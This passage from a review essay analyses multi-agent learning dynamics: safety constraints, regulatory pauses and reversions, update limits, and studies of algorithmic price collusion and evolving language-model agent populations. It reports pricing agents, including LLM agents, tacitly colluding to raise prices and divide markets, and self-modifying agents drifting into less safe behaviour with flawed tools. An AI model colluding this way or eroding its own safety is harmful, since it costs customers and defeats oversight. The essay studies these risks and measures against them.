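In one comparison, they moved the cost penalty from the reward to the loss function, and total cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. However, the results match those of ordinary EWC, which has no safety penalty, to the last reported digit. The recorded cost is probably a constant with respect to the weights, so adding it to the loss would not change the gradient, and the penalty would have no effect however large it was.

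### When the other agents adapt too

Both studies concern a single learner. Clipping still keeps the learner's weights in the box when other agents adapt, but the labels used to judge the box safe may become wrong if one of those agents starts using an action it never used before.

An engineer could prevent this by labelling an action safe only if it is safe whatever the other agents do. This works when one agent can prevent the harm alone. Suppose the delivery robots must not meet at the fire exit in more than 49 per cent of rounds. If one robot keeps its probability of choosing the yard at 0.51 or higher, the limit holds whatever the other robot learns.

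In this case the restriction also changes where learning goes. Under the replicator equation, the other robot's probability y of choosing the yard follows

$$\dot y = y(1-y)(2x-1)$$

where x is the clipped robot's probability. Since x is at least 0.51, y always rises, so the fire exit is no longer an attractor and both robots eventually settle in the yard. With a limit of 0.51, bringing the partner from 0.1 to 0.5 can take 110 time units. With a limit of 0.6 it takes at most 11.

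A rival can exploit the same kind of restriction. If the guard must choose the north gate at least 60 per cent of the time, the smuggler learns to use the south gate and gets through on 60 per cent of nights.

In other cases, no action is safe on its own. If the two drones must never share a landing pad, every pad is unsafe for each drone as long as the other might choose it. Their owners would have to certify them together, for example by restricting one drone to pads A and B and the other to pad C. The drones could then safely keep learning within these limits. For neural networks, each owner would clip its network's parameters to its own box, and someone would have to prove that every combination of networks from the boxes is safe.

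EWC is also hard to apply when partners keep learning, because it saves the important weights when a task ends. Coursey and colleagues assume that the agent knows when this happens, but partners that learn a little every day give it no signal that a task has ended.

### Pauses and reversions

For safety-critical systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulation could require operators to pause interactions or return agents to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold. It could also limit the number of agents, limit the size and frequency of their updates, or control the timing of those updates. Hammond and colleagues do not analyse when these measures would backfire, but even in simple games they can backfire in several ways.

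**Pauses** stop the trajectory without changing the current point or the learning map, so learning later continues towards the same attractor unless something changes during the pause. They help if people use the time to fix something, or if conditions outside the agents recover. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to each other, and a temporary halt in trading was part of the response.

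Pausing only some of the agents can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the job-choosing agents start with A at 0.4 and B at 0.9. Left alone, they would reach joint work after a temporary dip. If the operator pauses A's learning while both keep working, B becomes less willing to take the joint job. After 0.32 time units, or about 320 updates with a step size of 0.001, the agents cross into the basin that leads to solo work, and they will end there even if A resumes learning.

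**Reversions** move the current point back to an earlier one. If the delivery robots start at 0.49 and the operator returns both to that value whenever they reach the edge of the safe set, they stay safe but repeat the same drift about every 6,200 updates. The operator needs a saved strategy from the other side of 0.5 to end the loop.

Reverting only one robot may fail. If its partner is at 0.3, the reverted robot has to return to a value above 0.7 before the pair will settle in the yard. The learning map may also have changed since the operator saved the strategy. When a higher exploration rate has moved the job-choosing agents to solo work, the operator has to restore both the old rate and the old strategies. Restoring only one leaves the agents in solo work or sends them back to it. A reward report could specify in advance which strategies and settings to restore.

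### Limits on updates and on the number of agents

**Limits on update size** reduce how far the joint point moves in each update. Together with a limit on how often updates happen, they also determine how soon inspectors have to repeat a test.

Capping the size of updates has a different effect from lowering the learning rate. In the chaotic two-road game, where a is 15, reducing the drivers' learning rate by 40 per cent lowers a to 9 and makes the equilibrium stable. If the operator instead limits the daily change in log-odds to 0.1, the equilibrium stays unstable, but traffic settles into alternating between two shares only about two percentage points apart. The limit also slows the drivers' response. Moving from 20 to 70 per cent on the first road would take about 22 days, which could be dangerous if the other road has just become unsafe. Limiting only one agent can also change the outcome,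 as when A learns too slowly for B to keep choosing the joint job.

**Limits on update frequency** give agents more experience to draw on in each update. Larger samples reduce noise, but agents' reactions may also accumulate between updates. Suppose a is 5, so traffic settles almost immediately. If drivers may update only every second day and then react to the total delay over both days, each reaction is twice as strong. This has the same effect as raising a to 10, above the stability threshold of 9.5. An operator should therefore limit the total change over a period as well as the number of updates.

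**Desynchronised updates** reduce the number of agents that react to the same signal at once. Suppose the drivers form two equal groups that update on alternate days. Near an equilibrium where both groups split between the roads in the same way, each day multiplies a small deviation by

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,ab(1-b)$$

With a = 15 and b = 0.7, this factor is about −0.58, so the traffic settles even though each driver reacts as strongly as before.

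Taking turns is harmful when agents have to change together. If both delivery robots use the fire exit and an operator moves one to the yard, that robot never meets its partner there and learns to return to the exit. If the operator moved both at once, they would stay in the yard. This may be why Hammond and colleagues mention enforcing either synchronisation or desynchronisation.

**Limits on the number of agents** can reduce their combined influence, but not if the remaining agents become influential enough to make up the difference. In the example of models that affect the outcomes they predict, eight agents with an influence of 1 each were stable, but four with an influence of 3 each would not be, because their combined influence of 12 exceeds the threshold of about 8.5.

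### Learning rules that conserve a quantity

A designer can also make learning more predictable by choosing a rule that keeps some quantity constant. Hammond and colleagues point to early work on such rules and call for research on whether they scale to larger systems.

Some learning rules have conserved quantities. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) shows that gradient descent in Matching Pennies is equivalent to a mass on a spring, which keeps oscillating because its total energy stays constant. According to *Hamiltonian of polymatrix zero-sum games* (2025), a wider family of learning rules conserves a quantity called the Fenchel coupling in zero-sum games. For the guard and smuggler under the replicator equation, this means that p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant.

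A conserved quantity can keep agents within safe limits even if their learning never converges. But when the guard and the smuggler use multiplicative weights, its finite steps make their strategies spiral outwards.

Taking turns repairs this. Let u and v be the log-odds that the guard and the smuggler choose the north gate, and let the smuggler update only after seeing the guard's new strategy. Close to the equilibrium, the updates are

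$$u' = u + \gamma v, \qquad v' = v - \gamma u'$$

Substituting them shows that u² + γuv + v² stays exactly constant. With a step size of 0.1, a pair that starts one percentage point from the equilibrium therefore stays within about 1.05 points of it. Further from the equilibrium, the updates still preserve area in these coordinates, which rules out a spiral that widens with every loop.

Conservation preserves bad starts as well as good ones, and noise still makes the conserved quantity drift.

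A designer could make learning converge by having the agents reduce the conserved quantity instead. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) proves that this works in what it calls Hamiltonian games, provided, among other conditions, that the quantity grows without limit far from the centre. In the game where A pays B the product ab, ordinary gradient learning conserves (a² + b²)/2, so the agents circle the equilibrium. They would move straight to the equilibrium if they followed the downward slope of this quantity.

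The quantity is half the sum of the squared gradients, so one can calculate it for other games too, but reducing it there may be unsafe. For the job-choosing agents it is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(3q-2)^2+(3p-2)^2\right]$$

Reducing H leads the agents from every starting point to the mixed equilibrium, where B takes the joint job two thirds of the time, well below the 85 per cent its users need. To follow this rule, each agent also needs information about the other's payoffs, because it has to know how its own strategy affects the other's gradient.

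## Evidence from pricing algorithms and language-model agents

Most of the agents so far have had two or three actions and a known payoff table. Pricing software is a harder test for the theory, because firms already use it and researchers have simulated it in some detail. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of vendors had automated their prices by 2015. The worry is that competing programs will learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms, which is what competition law mostly targets.

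### Two firms that learn to set prices

Calvano and colleagues simulate two firms that each sell one product with a unit cost of 1. In every period, customers buy one of the products or nothing, and firm 1's share of them is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. If the firms played only once, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each. They would earn the most together, 0.34 each, at a price of about 1.92. But if one firm charges 1.92, the other can earn 0.41 in that period by charging 1.66, so high prices last only if something discourages undercutting.

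Each firm uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95 and chooses among 15 prices. It remembers both firms' last prices, which gives 225 possible states and 3,375 value estimates per firm. A point in the joint strategy space therefore has 6,750 coordinates, far too many to compute a Morse graph. The firms choose random prices with a probability that starts at 1 and decays exponentially. A session ends when neither firm's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods.

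Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. They measured the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the maximum joint profit. Average gains ranged from 70 to 90 per cent, although the pricing programs had no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. The table shows how sessions ended for one combination.

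| Prices at the end | Share of sessions | Profit gain | Sessions in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, same for both firms | 27.7% | 86.6% | 68.6% |
| Constant, different | 36.6% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 84.6% | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 79.3% | 2.5% |

The overall gain of 85 per cent means that profits were about 44 per cent above the competitive level. In the last two rows, prices cycle but strategies stay fixed, so all four rows describe fixed points in the joint strategy space. With only 225 states, a pair of fixed strategies must start repeating its prices within 225 periods.

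The learned strategies punish undercutting. If one firm cuts its price, the other responds with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually return to their earlier prices. When Calvano and colleagues removed the firms' memory, which makes punishment impossible, the profit gain fell almost to the level that the coarse price list alone can produce. It also fell to 16 per cent when they lowered the discount factor to 0.35.

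These fixed points take a long time to reach. In the middle of the tested range, sessions needed 850,000 periods on average, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. By then each firm was choosing a random price only about once in 5,000 periods. A firm that had to keep adapting to its market could not let exploration fade like this. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, though prices start to rise much earlier.

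### Cooperation without memory

High prices can also come from poor learning. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, in which firms without memory, which could not punish each other, restricted output even more than firms that could. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated strategies.

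Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how this can happen. Two agents each have two dollars, which they can invest in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and each agent gets half of it. If g is 1.8, each ends up with 3.6 dollars when both invest and 2 when neither does. If only one invests, it gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8. Keeping the money is always better for the individual agent, so the only equilibrium is that neither invests. For two sellers, investing corresponds to charging a high price, so customers pay more when the sellers cooperate.

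Both agents use Q-learning without memory and choose an action at random with probability ε. Each agent updates only its estimate for the action it just took, so when ε is 0.1, it updates its preferred action 19 times as often as the other.

While both agents invest, each occasionally tries keeping the money, which pays 3.8, so its estimate for keeping slowly rises. Eventually one agent switches to keeping, and the other soon follows. Both now get 2, so their estimates for keeping fall quickly. Their estimates for investing barely change because they rarely invest, and still reflect the time when both were investing. Both agents therefore go back to investing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

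To analyse it, they derive a mean-field equation for the agents' four estimates, which they call a fluid limit. It changes abruptly where an agent's two estimates are equal. In the cooperative case, learning pushes the estimates back towards that boundary from both sides, so the trajectory slides along it. For agents that start with identical estimates, it can come to rest there if

$$\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

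At that point they prefer to invest most of the time. From other starting estimates, or with more exploration, they learn to keep their money. The table gives the values from Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas.

| Growth factor g | Exploration limit | Time spent preferring to invest, at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

The cooperation disappears if the agents update both estimates at the same speed. To do this, each agent has to know what payoff the other action would have given. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that agents with this information stop preferring actions that are worse whatever the other agents do. An auction platform could provide the information by telling each bidder what it would have won with other bids.

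Two later papers question how much the fluid limit explains. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) argues that a deterministic limit cannot account for the random, recurring episodes seen in simulations. In its model, every version of the learning rule has the competitive outcome as its limit, but the versions differ greatly in their rare departures from it. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that memoryless Q-learners reach the Nash equilibrium in the long run if they keep exploring at random.

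This last result need not contradict Banchio and Mantegazza. The fluid limit describes a fixed period with very small steps, while the convergence proof sets no limit on how long convergence takes. The proof's subtitle is "Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall", and convergence could take longer than the market lasts.

### What the agents record

Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, shows that the long-run outcome can depend on what the programs remember. The agents are actor-critic learners with shrinking steps, so stochastic approximation applies. Their mean-field equation is

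$$\dot\rho = B(\rho) - \rho$$

where ρ contains all the agents' strategies and B(ρ) contains each agent's best reply to the others. As in Possnig's earlier work, the agents can learn stable equilibria but not unstable ones.

In Possnig's main example, two firms choose how much to produce, and more output lowers the price. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Without memory, the agents always learn it under Possnig's assumptions about the market. Now suppose both agents keep track of a shared state, A or B, and can choose a different quantity in each. Producing the competitive quantity in both states is unstable exactly when

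$$\left|\,BR' + \delta\,\frac{P'_{AB}+P'_{BA}}{\omega}\,\frac{u_2}{u_{11}}\right| > 1$$

BR′ is the slope of a firm's best reply in the one-round game, which lies between −1 and 0, and δ is the discount factor. P′_AB and P′_BA measure how much the chances of moving from A to B and from B to A rise with extra output. u₂ and u₁₁ describe how a firm's profit responds to its rival's output and to its own, and ω is a positive scaling factor.

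If the state records only whether the last price was low or high, P′_AB and P′_BA cancel. The competitive equilibrium is then as stable as it is without memory.

Suppose instead that a low price switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged. If one firm produces slightly less in state A, that state becomes more profitable for the other. The other firm then profits from staying in A, so it produces less there to keep the price high. In state B it produces more, because a low price takes both firms back to A. Each firm's response reinforces the other's, so a small difference between the states can grow. If BR′ is −1/2, the difference grows when the second term in the condition exceeds 1.5.

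Possnig proves that, in some markets with sufficiently patient agents, this memory rule makes the competitive equilibrium unstable and creates a collusive one. In the collusive equilibrium, agents keep output low in A and punish with high output in B. If this equilibrium is also stable, the agents have a positive chance of learning it. With the simpler memory rule, the competitive equilibrium is the only symmetric equilibrium in the same markets. An inspector would therefore need to know what the programs record as well as how they learn.

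The result does not rule out cycles or cover agents with constant step sizes. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) also characterise which payoffs Q-learners and gradient learners can reach when they remember recent play. They find that a wide range of collusive outcomes is possible, so knowing that agents remember past play is not enough to predict their prices.

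### Firms that never stop exploring

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, keep both the learning rate and the exploration rate constant. Their two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the investment game, and remember the last round. Each agent has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 combinations. The agents never settle permanently on one combination, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure cooperation by the share of time the agents spend in cooperative combinations.

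The two most important equilibria are the one in which both agents always defect and the one in which both use win-stay, lose-shift. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the agents cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice and otherwise defect. An agent leaves its current strategy when random errors reverse the order of two value estimates, which is more likely when the estimates are close together. Meylahn and Schäfer use this to predict which equilibrium lasts longer.

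A simplified version that ignores exploration shows how the comparison works. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. After dividing both by 1 − δ, the gaps between the better and the worse action along the path of play are

$$\text{win-stay, lose-shift: } (1+\delta)R - T - \delta P, \qquad \text{always defect: } P - S$$

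In the investment game with δ = 0.95, the first gap is positive when g is above 1.34, which makes win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium. The first gap is larger than the second only when g is above 1.51. When g is between these values, cooperation is possible, but defection should last longer.

In simulations, Meylahn and Schäfer's full rule predicted whether cooperation would dominate, with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The rule is a heuristic, and they conjecture but do not prove that the shares of time converge to a single distribution. The share of time is still useful to a regulator because the harm to customers depends on how long prices stay high.

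### Real markets and audits

Some evidence comes from real prices. Possnig cites a study by Assad and co-authors of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by 28 per cent after a critical mass of firms had adopted pricing algorithms. This suggests that the algorithms mattered, but it does not establish that they were learning or had reached a stable point, and firms rarely disclose how their software works.

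Meylahn and Schäfer also mention a 2024 proposal by Hartline and co-authors for auditing such algorithms. A regulator would test a seller's own data for regret, the profit the seller missed by not choosing other prices. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a firm that keeps charging 1.92 while its rival also charges 1.92 earns about 0.07 less per period than it would by charging 1.66, so it should fail the test. The regulator would not need to understand the algorithm, but the test, like any test of a learning system, would cover only the period in the data.

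### How language-model agents change

A language-model agent can change in several ways, and the theory does not fit all of them equally well.

| Channel | What changes | How it relates to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | The model's parameters | Steps can be small, so a mean-field equation may apply |
| Memory | Stored notes and past interactions | One new entry can change behaviour at once |
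| Prompts and tools | Instructions or code that the agent rewrites | A rewrite can be of any size, so there is no natural step size |
| Selection | Which agents or strategies survive into the next generation | Similar to the replicator equation if survivors are copied accurately |

Suppose the agents' weights are frozen and only their memories change. If each memory has a fixed maximum length and every possible next word always has some chance of being chosen, the population has a finite number of states and can eventually leave any convention by chance. However, many systems never choose very unlikely words, which can prevent the population from leaving.

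### Language models as firms

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning firms face practical barriers because they often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models can instead start from written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but each agent carried written plans and insights from one period to the next. The agents reached prices above the competitive level, and apparently harmless differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

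Firms run by language models can also divide up a market. In a 2024 experiment, firms with persistent memory sold several products and came to specialise in different ones without communicating directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate this experiment.

Experiments like these show that language models can reach collusive behaviour quickly, but they provide weaker evidence about long-run behaviour. Prices that are high at the end of a run may have settled or may still be moving slowly. Researchers could check by starting some runs at competitive prices and others at monopoly prices. If both groups ended at the same level, that would suggest a single attractor. If they stayed apart, there might be two.

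*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises the further problem that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents. Real firms use different models and private prompts, see different data and update at different times. Such differences also matter in the theory. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents come to rest when they start with identical estimates, but behave much less regularly when their initial estimates differ.

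### Generations, conventions and self-modification

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied selection among language-model agents. Twelve agents could donate resources to each other, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After each generation, the six most successful agents survived, and six new ones wrote strategies after seeing those of the survivors. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents achieved higher average scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which scored higher than groups of GPT-4o agents.

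All three models faced the same payoffs and selection rule, so no one could have predicted the difference from the payoffs alone. In the replicator equation, strategies spread by being copied, but here a new agent could write a strategy that no survivor had used, and what it wrote depended on the model. The populations moved in different directions over the ten generations, but the run was too short to show where they would have stopped.

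*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, provides better evidence of a convergence set. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name from a list and gained if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations came to use a single name. Once everyone uses the same name, any agent that switches alone loses, so theory predicts a stable equilibrium. To test this stability, the researchers added agents that always used a different name. A large enough group of them could change the convention. Some conventions also won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference.

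*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety of agents that improve themselves by changing their models, memories, tools or workflows. Some became less safe after accumulating memories of earlier tasks, and some created or reused tools with security flaws. These problems also affected agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent can therefore lose safe behaviour even if its weights have not changed since it passed a safety test. Comparing agents before and after such changes measures drift but cannot establish whether the loss would continue, level off or reverse.

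The studies therefore support different conclusions about long-run behaviour.

| Study | What changes | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Value estimates | Fixed strategies, once exploration has almost stopped |
| Possnig | Strategies, with shrinking steps | A proof of which equilibria learning can reach |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Value estimates, with constant steps | Shares of time, with no final strategy |
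| Ashery and colleagues | Memory | A shared convention, tested by disturbing it |
| Fish and colleagues | Notes and price history | High prices over a limited run |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies across generations | Drift over ten generations |
| Shao and colleagues | Model, memory, tools, workflow | Loss of safety, with no known end point |

### Whether frontier systems learn chaotically

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no chaotic learning dynamics in frontier systems. The later studies described here do not provide an example either.

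The clearest case of chaos in this literature is still a small model, with only four changing numbers. When Banchio and Mantegazza gave their two investing agents slightly different starting estimates, the distance between two nearly identical trajectories grew by 20 orders of magnitude. But the agents spent over 90 per cent of the time close to the point where both were indifferent between their actions. The fluid limit for identical agents therefore predicted fairly well how often they would cooperate, although nobody could have predicted their individual choices far in advance.

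Vallinder and Hughes report that the same model produced different outcomes from different random seeds, and suggest that this may reflect sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Such sensitivity is characteristic of chaos, but tiny differences at the start can also lead to different outcomes in a non-chaotic system with two attractors, such as the delivery robots. Random sampling can also separate two runs that start in the same state.

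Researchers could tell these explanations apart by running two copies of a population with the same random numbers and changing one small detail in one copy's memory or weights. If the system were chaotic, the copies would keep separating after small changes, even late in the run. If it had two attractors, small changes would usually die out once each copy had settled. This is harder to measure with text than with prices, because changing a single word can be a large disturbance, and researchers would first have to define a distance between two memories.
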